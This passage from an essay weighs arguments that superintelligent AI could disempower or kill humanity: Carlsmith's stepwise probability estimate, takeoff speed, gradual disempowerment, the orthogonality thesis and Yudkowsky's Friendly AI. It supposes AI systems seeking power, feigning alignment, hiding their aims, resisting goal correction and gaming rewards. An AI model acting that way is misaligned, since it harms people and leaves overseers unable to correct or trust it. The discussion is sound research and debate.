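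Together, these arguments make a powerful case because they do not depend on predicting any particular goal or weapon. If they are right, nearly any goal a machine could have leads to human extinction.

The argument is open to doubt at several points. According to a review in Lawfare, the book does not settle how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. The evolution analogy is also mixed evidence, since humans use contraception but also love their children, which is close to what evolution selected for. Soares's remark is about machines that do not care about people at all. A machine that controlled the solar system could keep eight billion people comfortable on a tiny fraction of its resources, so even slight concern for them might be enough for them to survive, though it would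 not keep them in charge. For extinction to be the default, training must miss human welfare almost completely, and the analogy does not establish that it would.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect an intelligence explosion, but their argument does not strictly depend on one. The condition in their title, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is that somebody builds a superhuman machine. Researchers could build one after forty years of ordinary work, and it could be as indifferent to people as a machine that had rewritten itself over a weekend.

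An intelligence explosion does make their conclusion more likely. If ability jumps from well below the dangerous level to well above it, developers have no chance to study machines near that level. If ability rises slowly, they might catch a machine that tries to take over and narrowly fails, and they might use other machines to watch it. Even then, some machine must be the first that could succeed, but developers would know much more about it by the time they built it.

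### Carlsmith's estimate

Few people who make this kind of argument attach a number to each step. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did so in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an April 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. He calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They need not be superintelligent, and he puts less weight than some other writers on very rapid self-improvement.

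His argument has six premises, all about the period up to 2070. Each percentage is his probability for a premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
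| Some of the systems in use seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounds the result to about 5%. He would add a percentage point or two for disasters in which AI systems seek power but some of the premises are false.

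The two 40% figures lower the total the most. Developers need only build a system that does not seek power in the circumstances it will actually meet, and Carlsmith is unsure how hard that is. He thinks it would be very difficult to build one that never sought power in any circumstances. A system could fool developers by pretending to be better aligned than it is, but that is a fairly specific pattern of behaviour and they will be looking for it. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists a related precondition, that some systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use.

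The other 40% reflects Carlsmith's view that people might contain a machine that had already done great harm. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far short of ending human power. After an incident that large, he would expect product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. He notes that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have chosen not to clone humans. But he thinks competition could push developers to keep using risky systems, and that a misaligned machine could hide its aims for a long time.

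The estimate covers the chance that anyone builds such systems at all, which a believer in the Singularity already accepts. Someone who raises the first two premises to 100% and keeps Carlsmith's other figures gets:

0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.099, or 9.9%

This figure is nearly double Carlsmith's answer, but still far from expecting catastrophe. It is probably too low for the Singularity, because a superintelligence would be more capable than an APS system needs to be, and Carlsmith says his numbers would rise if he assumed sufficiently advanced systems.

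Changing the two figures of 40% makes more difference. Suppose a person keeps the rest of Carlsmith's estimate but puts the difficulty of alignment and the growth to full disempowerment at 80% each:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.206, or 20.6%

Doubling two of the factors quadrupled the total. A person who made all four changes would put the probability of catastrophe at 39.5%, which is alarming but still below 50%.

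Carlsmith did not regard his figures as stable. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. In May 2022 he added a note saying his estimate had risen to more than 10%.

The catastrophe Carlsmith has in mind is a permanent loss of power to machines, which people could survive, so none of these figures is a probability of extinction. He mentions extinction as one way machines could disempower humans, but he also says a machine could gain most of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. On his original figures, the probability of disempowerment is 5.4%, so the probability of extinction by this route is at most that. It would be 2.7% if half of all such takeovers killed everyone.

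### Do long chains understate the risk?

Yudkowsky thinks that people who multiply the probabilities of each step in an argument like this tend to get a final probability that is too low, a mistake he calls the "Multiple Stage Fallacy". Carlsmith discusses three ways it could happen.

People may fail to imagine what they would believe if the earlier premises had come true. If misaligned machines had done a trillion dollars of damage despite years of warnings, that would be evidence that the world is bad at controlling machines, which should make the next step look more likely. The number of steps can also distort the answer. A forecaster who never went above 90% could give an argument with twenty steps a probability of at most about 12%, even if every step were practically certain. The conclusion can also be true even if a premise is false, for instance if someone builds a dangerous system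 out of curiosity, without a strong incentive.

Carlsmith accepts the last point and treats his total as a lower bound. He replies to the others that a short argument can mislead in the opposite direction, because readers can overlook how many things have to happen. He repeats the estimate with only three premises: APS systems become feasible (65%), safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive (35%), and the unsafe ones disempower humanity on a catastrophic scale (20%). The product is 4.6%, almost the same as before. When he reframes the premises as reasons to think things will go well, he gets about a 95% chance of avoiding the catastrophe.

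This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since the same person produced all the figures and knew what the first answer had been. Carlsmith admits he had got used to thinking in terms of the six premises. He also says his estimate could be too high, because very specific pictures of the future usually turn out wrong and most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. So the objection is a good reason not to trust the 5%, but it does not justify replacing it with a figure like 95%, because some events do require many things to go wrong.

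### How fast would it happen?

The speed of progress matters mainly to the claim that correction comes too late. Carlsmith observes that rapid progress leaves less time to learn from failures and makes a lead of a few months a larger advantage.

Thorstad argues that progress will probably not be fast enough for a singularity. He first points out how strong the claim is. In one of Bostrom's models, machine intelligence takes 7.5 months to double for the first time, yet it reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when it approaches infinity. Thorstad thinks claims like this need extraordinary evidence, because many things grow very fast for a while and then slow down. For example, a famous 1960 model predicted that the world's population would become infinite by 2026.

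His other reasons concern what would slow the machines down:

- **Ideas get harder to find.** In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than 40 drugs that US regulators approved. By the 2000s it led to fewer than one. Thorstad thinks the problem lies in the subject and not in the researchers, so machines would face it too.
- **Bottlenecks.** If machines could make nine-tenths of a process instantaneous but could not speed up the rest, the whole process would be only ten times faster.
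- **Physical limits.** Chips need energy, money and factories, and the transistors on the best chips are only about ten times as wide as an atom.
- **Weak returns to computing power.** The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought at best linear improvement.

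The best-known argument for extinction, from Bostrom and Yudkowsky, uses a fast takeoff to explain how one machine could become powerful enough to impose its will on everybody. Thorstad argues that without a fast takeoff, anyone who predicts catastrophe must explain why rival machines and alert humans would not restrain the most powerful one, and how a machine with ordinary abilities such as hacking and persuasion could end humanity. He points out that even a deliberate attempt to kill everyone with all existing nuclear weapons would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. He does not think Carlsmith has shown enough on these points.

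*Rebooting the singularity*, by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research and a co-author, replies to sceptics such as Thorstad. It separates a weak version of the singularity hypothesis from a strong one and argues that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. It also assumes that doubling the computing power behind AI researchers is roughly like doubling their number. A critic objected that identical copies would share the same blind spots. One author answered that copies could retrain and have new ideas, and that a laboratory that kept hiring more humans would have to accept less and less talented ones. Much of the disagreement about speed depends on which of the two is right, and both were arguing largely from intuition.

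In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) try to use measurement rather than intuition to determine when AI could keep speeding up its own progress without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. In their models, the intelligence explosion that Good thought certain may not follow even if machines do all the research, because ideas may get harder to find or some other input may run short.

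Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three quantities multiply to more than 1. The first is the return to research, meaning how fast algorithms improve compared with how fast research effort grows. They estimate that both have been tripling every year, so the return is about 1. The second is how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5. The third, and the least certain, is how much research effort rises with each gain in capability. Given the other two estimates, it must be greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

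They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many AI tests into one score. The condition is that each additional point must make AI research about 15% more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, for example, so switching to the newer model would have to make the company's AI research about 15% more productive. Framing the question this way avoids Thorstad's puzzle about what it would mean for a machine to be 33 million times more intelligent, because the question is only how much faster research goes.

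The economists then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point. At 15% a point, the gain would have been about ninefold.

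By this estimate, AI progress was not sustaining its own acceleration over the period. The fourfold figure is the engineers' impression, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. If so, the true figure is even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average, and they believe the effect is growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities and employs two of the economists, calls the calibration "very loose" and says the economists cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

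Acceleration could also be narrow. AI might rapidly get better at mathematics, improving algorithms and other tasks where a computer can check the answer, while improving slowly in messier areas. Such an AI might be superhuman at AI research but poor at politics or military command, which would make it less likely to prevail over humanity. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term, but that it could spill over into broader abilities.

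The paper says that sudden gains in capability would make misaligned AI more dangerous by leaving less time to put safeguards in place, but it does not forecast extinction. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise says that AI systems fully capable of building their own successors might increase the risk of humans losing control.

Evidence about speed should therefore change a person's estimate of the danger without settling it. Suppose someone thinks that people would fail to correct a misaligned machine in time with probability 60% if takeoff is fast and 20% if it is slow. If they give a fast takeoff a 30% chance, the overall probability of failure is 32%. If Thorstad persuades them to lower that chance to 10%, the overall probability falls by a quarter, to 24%, and most of that comes from slow takeoffs.

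### Extinction without an explosion

A person can also expect AI to end humanity without expecting an intelligence explosion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) calls AI "prepotent" if deploying it would transform the Earth at least as much as humanity has and humanity could not stop it. Prepotent AI need not be superintelligent. A network of automated mines, power stations and factories that could maintain and expand itself might qualify, even if no machine in it were smarter than a person.

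Critch and Krueger think such a technology would be deadly unless people designed it with great care. Humans need a narrow range of temperatures and the right air, water and food, and most ways of transforming the planet would not preserve these conditions. Their argument relies on human biology instead of the claim that a machine has reasons to seek power. They also consider how people could create such a technology unintentionally, for instance if companies and countries raced each other or if machines gradually displaced humans from the economy.

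*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) develops the last possibility. Governments, companies and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. A state that needs its citizens' taxes and military service has to give some weight to what they want. If AI took over the work, the fighting and much of the decision-making, that pressure would weaken, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People who had lost their economic value would have less political influence, which would make it harder to win back a share of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could end in an existential catastrophe without any single transformative advance in AI.

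In the takeover story, correction comes too late because people run out of time. In the gradual story they may have decades to change course, but each step is profitable for somebody, and any country or company that refuses to take it falls behind.

People could lose their influence and still survive. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes how that loss could lead to death, with AI displacing people from paid work until they cannot afford what they need to survive. But an economy rich enough to do without human labour could easily feed everybody, so people would starve only if whoever or whatever controlled it chose not to feed them or had other uses for the land and energy. The gradual route is therefore a stronger argument for lasting loss of control than for extinction.

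The gradual route also depends on some assumptions about technology. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, points out that they take uninterrupted progress in AI for granted. Someone who expects AI to stall soon can therefore reject both the sudden and gradual scenarios. It is still possible to expect only steady progress, reject the Singularity and be a pessimist. For example, if a person gave the Singularity a 10% chance, and extinction a 20% chance with it and a 60% chance without it, their overall probability of extinction would be 56%.

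## Would a superintelligence be moral because it is intelligent?

The argument that a superintelligence would cause human extinction assumes that its goals would conflict with human survival. Many people find this hard to believe, because they expect anything so intelligent to see that killing everyone is wrong. Chalmers connects the question to a dispute between the eighteenth-century philosophers David Hume and Immanuel Kant. Hume held that reason does not determine what to value, so a perfectly rational system could have any values. Kant held that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be fully moral.

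If Kant is right that rationality leads to morality, and rationality grows with intelligence, Chalmers writes, an intelligence explosion should bring a "morality explosion". The resulting machines would be supermoral as well as superintelligent, and presumably benign. A person could then believe in the Singularity and expect it to go well because the machines would be so intelligent.

Chalmers points out several gaps in this reasoning. A machine might be intelligent without being rational. Kant may have meant a special sort of rationality that already includes morality, which an intelligent machine could lack. Intelligence could also influence a machine's values without improving them, for instance by making it value mathematics more. Chalmers leans towards Hume, but he notes that people who discuss AI tend to assume a Humean design, in which goals are separate from reasoning. He thinks such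 designs are possible, at least in limited systems, but does not find it obvious that all AI systems will have one, that humans have one, or that it is an effective route to AI.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom gave the Humean side its usual form for machines in the 2012 paper that also introduced instrumental convergence. His orthogonality thesis is that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go together with "more or less any final goal". A final goal is one that an agent pursues for its own sake.

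Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than this. Derek Parfit, for example, imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it falls on a Tuesday, and who would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on whether it is, because his argument requires only that such a man could be very good at planning.

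The words "more or less" allow for exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long. For similar reasons, Armstrong says in *General Purpose Intelligence* that the thesis is false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated to use, such as one that takes twenty years to check. These exclusions don't protect humans, since the goal of killing everyone is simple and does not refer to the agent's intelligence.

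Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs, such as the belief that an act is immoral, can motivate an agent without any desire. An agent might still have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever acquiring them. Its mind might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires.

Armstrong argues that someone who denies the orthogonality thesis would have to claim that there is some goal no highly capable agent could have. They would also have to claim that a rich society with a million years and every incentive could neither build a machine to pursue that goal nor pursue it itself. This is hard to believe, since human societies have pursued a great variety of goals, including the extermination of other peoples.

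Armstrong also notes that scientists have ranged from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton. On the other side, Dung (2024), in *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, repeats the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's remark that very few great scientists supported Nazism. Neither observation is strong evidence about machines, because scientists are all human and share an evolved nature that a machine need not have.

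The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible. Bostrom says in a note that it does not imply that giving a superintelligence a particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that people defend this modest claim and then use it to suggest that hostile AI is likely. The objection is fair. Bostrom's reason for pessimism is a separate claim, that a superintelligence that wants only to calculate digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare.

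### A machine that counts sand

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. Suppose its goal requires the count to be accurate at all times, and visitors change the number of grains by carrying sand away in their shoes.

1. The machine starts out about as intelligent as a person. It tolerates the visitors because it cannot keep them away.
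2. It becomes superintelligent. After reading all of moral philosophy, it can explain better than any human why killing the visitors would be wrong.
3. It works out that its count would be more accurate if there were no people, who might also switch it off.
4. It considers whether to go on counting sand or to do something worthier.

On Hume's view, the machine can know all about morality without being moved by it, just as a person can know the rules of a religion without following them. At the fourth step, it judges the alternatives by its existing goal. Almost any of them would make its count less accurate, so it keeps counting, and it kills the visitors if it can do so without risk to its count.

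On Kant's view, the second step changes what the machine will do. Anyone who fully understands that killing is wrong has a reason not to kill, whatever else they want. The machine would see that not everyone could act on the principle of removing whoever gets in their way, and it would drop the plan. It might still count sand if it could do so without harming anyone.

The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked the mathematician Olle Häggström why a superintelligent machine that makes paperclips could not recognize that another goal was more valuable and switch to it. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, recalls answering that the machine's real goal would then always have been something like making paperclips until a worthier goal turned up. He concedes that this answer is somewhat circular. It assumes that machines can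 have stable final goals of the kind Hume's view allows, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

Even on Hume's view, a machine may sometimes have reason to change its final goal. Häggström imagines a stronger machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. In return, the stronger machine will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. Agreeing leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip maker rewrites its goal. Bostrom adds that an agent might change its goals to win the trust of trading partners. Such changes serve the old goal, so there is no reason to expect them to lead towards morality.

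### Two notions of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that the case for risk depends on an ambiguity. As they reconstruct it, the first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is the orthogonality thesis. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

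In the premise about the Singularity, "intelligence" means the general intelligence humans have, but much more of it. People can reflect on their goals and sometimes change them on ethical grounds, so a machine far better than people at nearly everything should be able to do so too. In the orthogonality thesis, "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal an agent has. A chess program has a lot of this skill at chess, but it has no information about the world beyond the board and threatens nobody.

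Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with a general. The soldier finds good ways to carry out an order, while the general keeps reconsidering what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. To threaten humanity, a machine would have to think like the general. A chess computer, for instance, would have to realise that it could play better if it controlled the electricity supply.

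But Müller and Cannon ask why a system that can think that broadly would stop before questioning its goal. They imagine a hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who warn of existential risk suppose it could work out that it cannot win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But they do not suppose it could conclude that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon think this limit on its reasoning is arbitrary.

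Suppose someone accepts both premises, each in the sense that makes it true. They believe that a machine with general intelligence would escape human control, and that a machine with merely instrumental intelligence could have any goal. It does not follow that the machine that escapes control could have any goal. A calculator works as well for a thief as for a charity, but an accountant, who can also do sums, may not be as willing to help the thief. This person could therefore deny, without contradiction, that superintelligence endangers humanity.

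Müller and Cannon could not conclude that superintelligence is safe, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. They say they may have made a mistake or missed another argument. They also think that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people design or use it badly.

### The replies to Müller and Cannon

Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He finds it hard to think of any aspect of intelligence that would not serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, since the definition of superintelligence requires this. But he thinks it would rarely or never revise them outside special cases, such as a threat from a stronger machine.

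He explains the Go machine's thoughts by distinguishing between being able to consider a claim and being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence can consider any claim that a human can, but more intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. The same applies to the claim that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. To a machine that cares only about Go, this claim means that killing all humans would make it win fewer games. That is false if other things really are equal, so the machine's intelligence leads it to reject the claim.

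Dung's simpler reply is that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence could write the world's best ethics papers without wanting to act on their conclusions.

These replies answer the charge of ambiguity. General intelligence gives a machine the ability to question its goals, but Müller and Cannon's objection also requires it to give the machine a motive to replace bad goals with good ones. The line they call arbitrary can be explained by the Go machine's goal of winning, which gives it a reason to act on the thought that it cannot win while switched off, but no similar reason to act on the thought that promises matter. Müller and Cannon foresaw that someone might add the premise that a machine could have moral insight without moral motivation, and they rightly said that this premise would need its own defence.

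The replies are less convincing about machines without one clear final goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people do revise their goals and act on the new ones. Dung suggests that people's real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which they do not revise. But hunger strikers refuse food for a cause, so people can at least overrule these drives. Dung also says that machines may differ from people in this respect. Some may, but a machine with many loose and conflicting goals might change them after reflection, as people do. The change could be for the worse, because people have sometimes reasoned their way into fanaticism.

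Accepting the orthogonality thesis does not commit a person to expecting extinction either. Häggström defends the argument for existential risk, but he puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next hundred years at around 10%.

### Knowing what is right and acting on it

Moral realism is the view that there are objective moral truths. A moral realist may hope that a superintelligence will discover those truths, as it will discover truths of physics, and so become good. Häggström shows that this hope depends on three claims:

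- There is an objectively true morality.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows what it is will act on it.

He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and moral realism is only the first claim in it. Suppose the true morality consisted of the Ten Commandments. The Go machine could work out that killing all humans would break one of them billions of times, and kill them anyway because it cares about Go and not the commandments.

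The third claim is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgements necessarily motivate the people who make them. Dung cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, but only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, which would make the share smaller. Many internalists also hold weaker versions, in which moral judgements motivate only people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal, or in which other motives can override the moral motive.

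Dung argues that even a strong internalism, on which nobody can sincerely judge that they ought to do something without some motivation to do it, would not protect anyone. Internalists accept that some people, perhaps including psychopaths, can talk expertly about right and wrong and not care, but they say that such people are not making genuine moral judgements. They would have to say the same about a machine that said killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, so internalism does not rule out such a machine.

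Özkural (2014) thinks in *Godseed* that more intelligence helps agents understand ethics and form better goals, and that making paperclips is a misleading example because intelligent design requires intelligent goals. He is right that no sensible developer would choose such a goal, but that concerns the developer's intelligence. A machine that ended up with a bad goal by accident would still need a motive to correct it.

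The philosopher Peter Railton offers a better reason for hope. He suggests that learning to respond to moral features of a situation and learning to respond to evidence may depend on each other, and he points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. If he is right, developers could not easily build a highly intelligent machine that was blind to morality. Dung answers that moral abilities are not goals. This may not fully answer Railton, since someone who responds properly to another person's suffering seems to care about it at least a little. But the evidence from psychopaths is about how human minds develop, and machines may develop differently.

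Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get more of whatever its developers reward. Developers can train systems to excel at earning almost any reward, however pointless. Systems that play video games have found ways to collect points without playing as intended, for instance by moving in circles indefinitely. They became more skilful without acquiring better goals. But these systems could not think about ethics, so they are weak evidence about a machine that understands it. Dung also leaves open whether systems that can do a wide range of complex real-world tasks could become more skilful without acquiring better goals.

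The truth could also lie between Hume's view and Kant's. Häggström credits Armstrong with the suggestion that a machine's goals can be thought of as changing while it reflects, until they settle. The machine can end up with almost any goals if the orthogonality thesis is right, but with only one set if the Moral Realism Tall Order is right. Between these extremes, there might be a limited number of sets it could end up with, some good for humans and others terrible. Developers would then have to start the machine with goals close to a good set.

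### Would a moral machine keep humans alive?

Even if a superintelligence were certain to be moral, humans would be safe only if morality favoured their survival. Chalmers allows that replacing humans with more intelligent and complex beings might improve the world, and if it would, a moral machine might do it. Its developers could not rely on instructions to protect people, because on a view like Kant's, a sufficiently intelligent system might reject its predecessors' values as irrational.

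Häggström recalls an example from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). If the true morality is hedonistic utilitarianism, agents should produce as much pleasure and as little suffering as possible. A moral superintelligence would then have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure per kilogram per second. Human brains are far from the best arrangement, so everybody would die.

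Bostrom suggests a compromise that people could adopt if they were able to choose the machine's values. The machine could turn almost the whole accessible universe into hedonium but leave a preserve for humans, perhaps the Milky Way. It would still have about a hundred billion other galaxies to use for producing pleasure. A machine that was certain to follow hedonistic utilitarianism would have no moral reason to accept this compromise, because it could produce more pleasure by using the Milky Way too.

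Other moral theories give humans more protection. Kant held that nobody may treat people merely as means, so a machine that was moral in his sense could hardly kill them for their atoms. But it might still help bring about human extinction without killing anyone, for instance by persuading people to stop having children. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best solution, and that it might not involve harming anyone. They doubt that people should call such an outcome a "risk". Dung says if extinction were morally good, people probably ought not to resist it.

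Trusting a superintelligence to be moral can therefore raise a person's estimate of the chance of extinction. Suppose that someone gives the Moral Realism Tall Order a 30% chance of being true, and thinks that, if the Singularity happens, the probability of extinction is 40% if the Tall Order is false. If they are fairly sure that morality favours keeping humans, they might put the probability at 10% if the Tall Order is true:

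0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.31, or 31%

If they are fairly sure that morality favours hedonium, they might put it at 90% instead:

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55, or 55%

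## Does the call for Friendly AI concede that extinction is the default?

Yudkowsky himself once hoped that a superintelligence would be moral because it was intelligent. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) recalled making a huge philosophical blunder at sixteen about how morality works. He thought he only had to create a powerful self-improving process and "wave it cheerily on its way". He didn't admit until he was twenty that this left a problem unsolved.

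Yudkowsky's answer was Friendly AI, his term for a superintelligence designed to be reliably beneficial to humans, even as it rewrites itself. He expected the Singularity throughout, but he did not expect extinction when he first called for Friendly AI. A reader could take this call as an admission that any other superintelligence would kill everyone, and Yudkowsky later came to believe something close to that.

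### In a hurry

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who worked with the Singularity Institute, remembers the young Yudkowsky as more excited than frightened. In *Superintelligence*, a review of Bostrom's book of the same name, Goertzel (2015) quotes a 1996 essay in which Yudkowsky extrapolated computing speeds to a Singularity in 2021 and added that he would like to do it sooner. On 1 January 2000, Yudkowsky (2000) announced *The Plan to Singularity*, with a target date of 2010. He wrote in the plan that he intended to spend his life making it real.

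Yudkowsky thought that delay meant more deaths. In the *Principles*, he put daily deaths at 150,000 and wrote that all four of his grandparents were alive and he wanted them to stay that way. He also thought that somebody would eventually create either a superweapon or a superintelligence, and that a superintelligence could at least have a conscience. He believed that forcing researchers to slow down would only drive the work into secrecy, probably under rogue states or terrorists.

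Whether haste saves lives depends on how dangerous the Singularity is. If the Singularity would end death, then at 150,000 deaths a day, delaying it by a year means about 55 million more deaths. About six billion people were alive in 2000, so each percentage point of extinction risk was equivalent to 60 million expected deaths. Waiting a year would therefore have saved lives on balance if the extra safety work cut the risk by more than about 0.9 percentage points. Someone who trusts superintelligence to be good expects no such reduction and so has good reason to hurry, while someone who thinks that safety takes work may expect a much larger one.

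When Yudkowsky revised the *Principles* in April 2001, he was somewhere between these positions. He wrote that he had once been sure superintelligent meant super-ethical. He still thought this was probably true, but he no longer knew whether a superintelligence's ethics would look like kindness and love to a human. He described a future in which superintelligences had no particular reason to be fond of people and broke them up for their atoms, and he added that the superintelligences might then be right and humans wrong.

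### What a Friendly design had to do

Two months later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) defined Friendly AI as AI that benefits humans and does not harm them, from the time it can make plans in the real world and however far it develops after that. A designer could not rely on the system being stupid or believing something false, because such a safeguard would fail once the system became intelligent enough.

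The system's goals also had to stay intact as it improved itself. A self-improving machine rewrites the code that produces its decisions, including the code for its goals. If each rewrite had a 99.9% chance of leaving the goals intact, the chance that they would still be intact after a thousand rewrites would be about 37%, and after ten thousand, less than 0.01%.

The machine would have a reason to prevent such accidents, since a machine that wants to help people will not willingly turn into one that doesn't. But a machine with a faulty goal would have the same reason to preserve it. Developers might tell a machine to prevent pain, and realise later that it plans to keep everyone sedated. If preventing pain is all it wants, it will resist the correction, because people would feel more pain afterwards.

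Yudkowsky therefore wanted goals that were both stable and open to correction. He divided the work into friendship content, the machine's ability to decide particular questions correctly; friendship acquisition, its ability to learn what friendliness requires; and friendship structure, which makes it want to learn. He thought that only the structural problem was unique to Friendly AI. A machine with the right structure would be sensitive to what its programmers meant as well as what they typed. If they told it that people value other things besides freedom from pain, they would be helping it do what it was already trying to do. Yudkowsky considered this important because he thought programmers would almost certainly make mistakes.

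In 2001 he was fairly hopeful. He advised readers not to give up too soon, and did not think it would be very hard to make friendliness withstand faulty code, at least once a self-modifying AI could write the code. He wanted people to look back on an easy win with plenty of safety margin. One success he imagined was a "Sysop", a superintelligence that would act as the operating system for all the matter in human space. Nobody could kill, harm or alter anyone else without permission, just as nobody can break a law of physics.

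### Asking people what they would want

In *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky assumed that a friendly machine would be guided by what individuals want. It would try to fulfil their requests and would not cause them involuntary pain, death or alteration. His 2004 essay proposed a more elaborate aim, coherent extrapolated volition. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his *volition*, because Fred would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was. LessWrong's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes the aim as a machine that does what people want it to do rather than what they tell it to do.

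The machine would do for all of humanity what a helpful friend does for Fred:

1. It builds a model of each person's mind, perhaps from a complete reading of the brain.
2. It works out what these people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further in one another's company.
3. It checks how far to trust each result. Yudkowsky called unpredictability "spread" and self-contradiction "muddle". "Distance" was his word for how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now.
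4. It looks for wishes that cohere. A strong, clear preference of 10% of humanity could outweigh a weak and muddled preference of 60%.
5. It acts on the wishes that cohere and leaves the other questions open.

Suppose Fred decides to murder Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. The machine finds that Fred really hates Steve, that Fred thinks hatred is never a good reason to kill, and that he hopes to outgrow his hatred. If he had outgrown it, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky would not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

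In this first version, he wanted the machine to act more readily on a warning than on a positive demand. For example, if people's distant future selves would probably attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons no one today could understand, that might not justify filling people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably would justify stopping people from destroying existing cheesecakes.

Yudkowsky meant the procedure only as a starting point. Its first task was to find out what humanity would want in its place, which might be a different kind of AI or no AI at all. If people would not want their extrapolated wishes carried out, the system would replace itself or shut down. Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list message that setting a working Friendly AI in motion is the same thing as carrying out an approximation of what extrapolated humanity wants. He did not picture the AI as a separate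 being that tries to please people.

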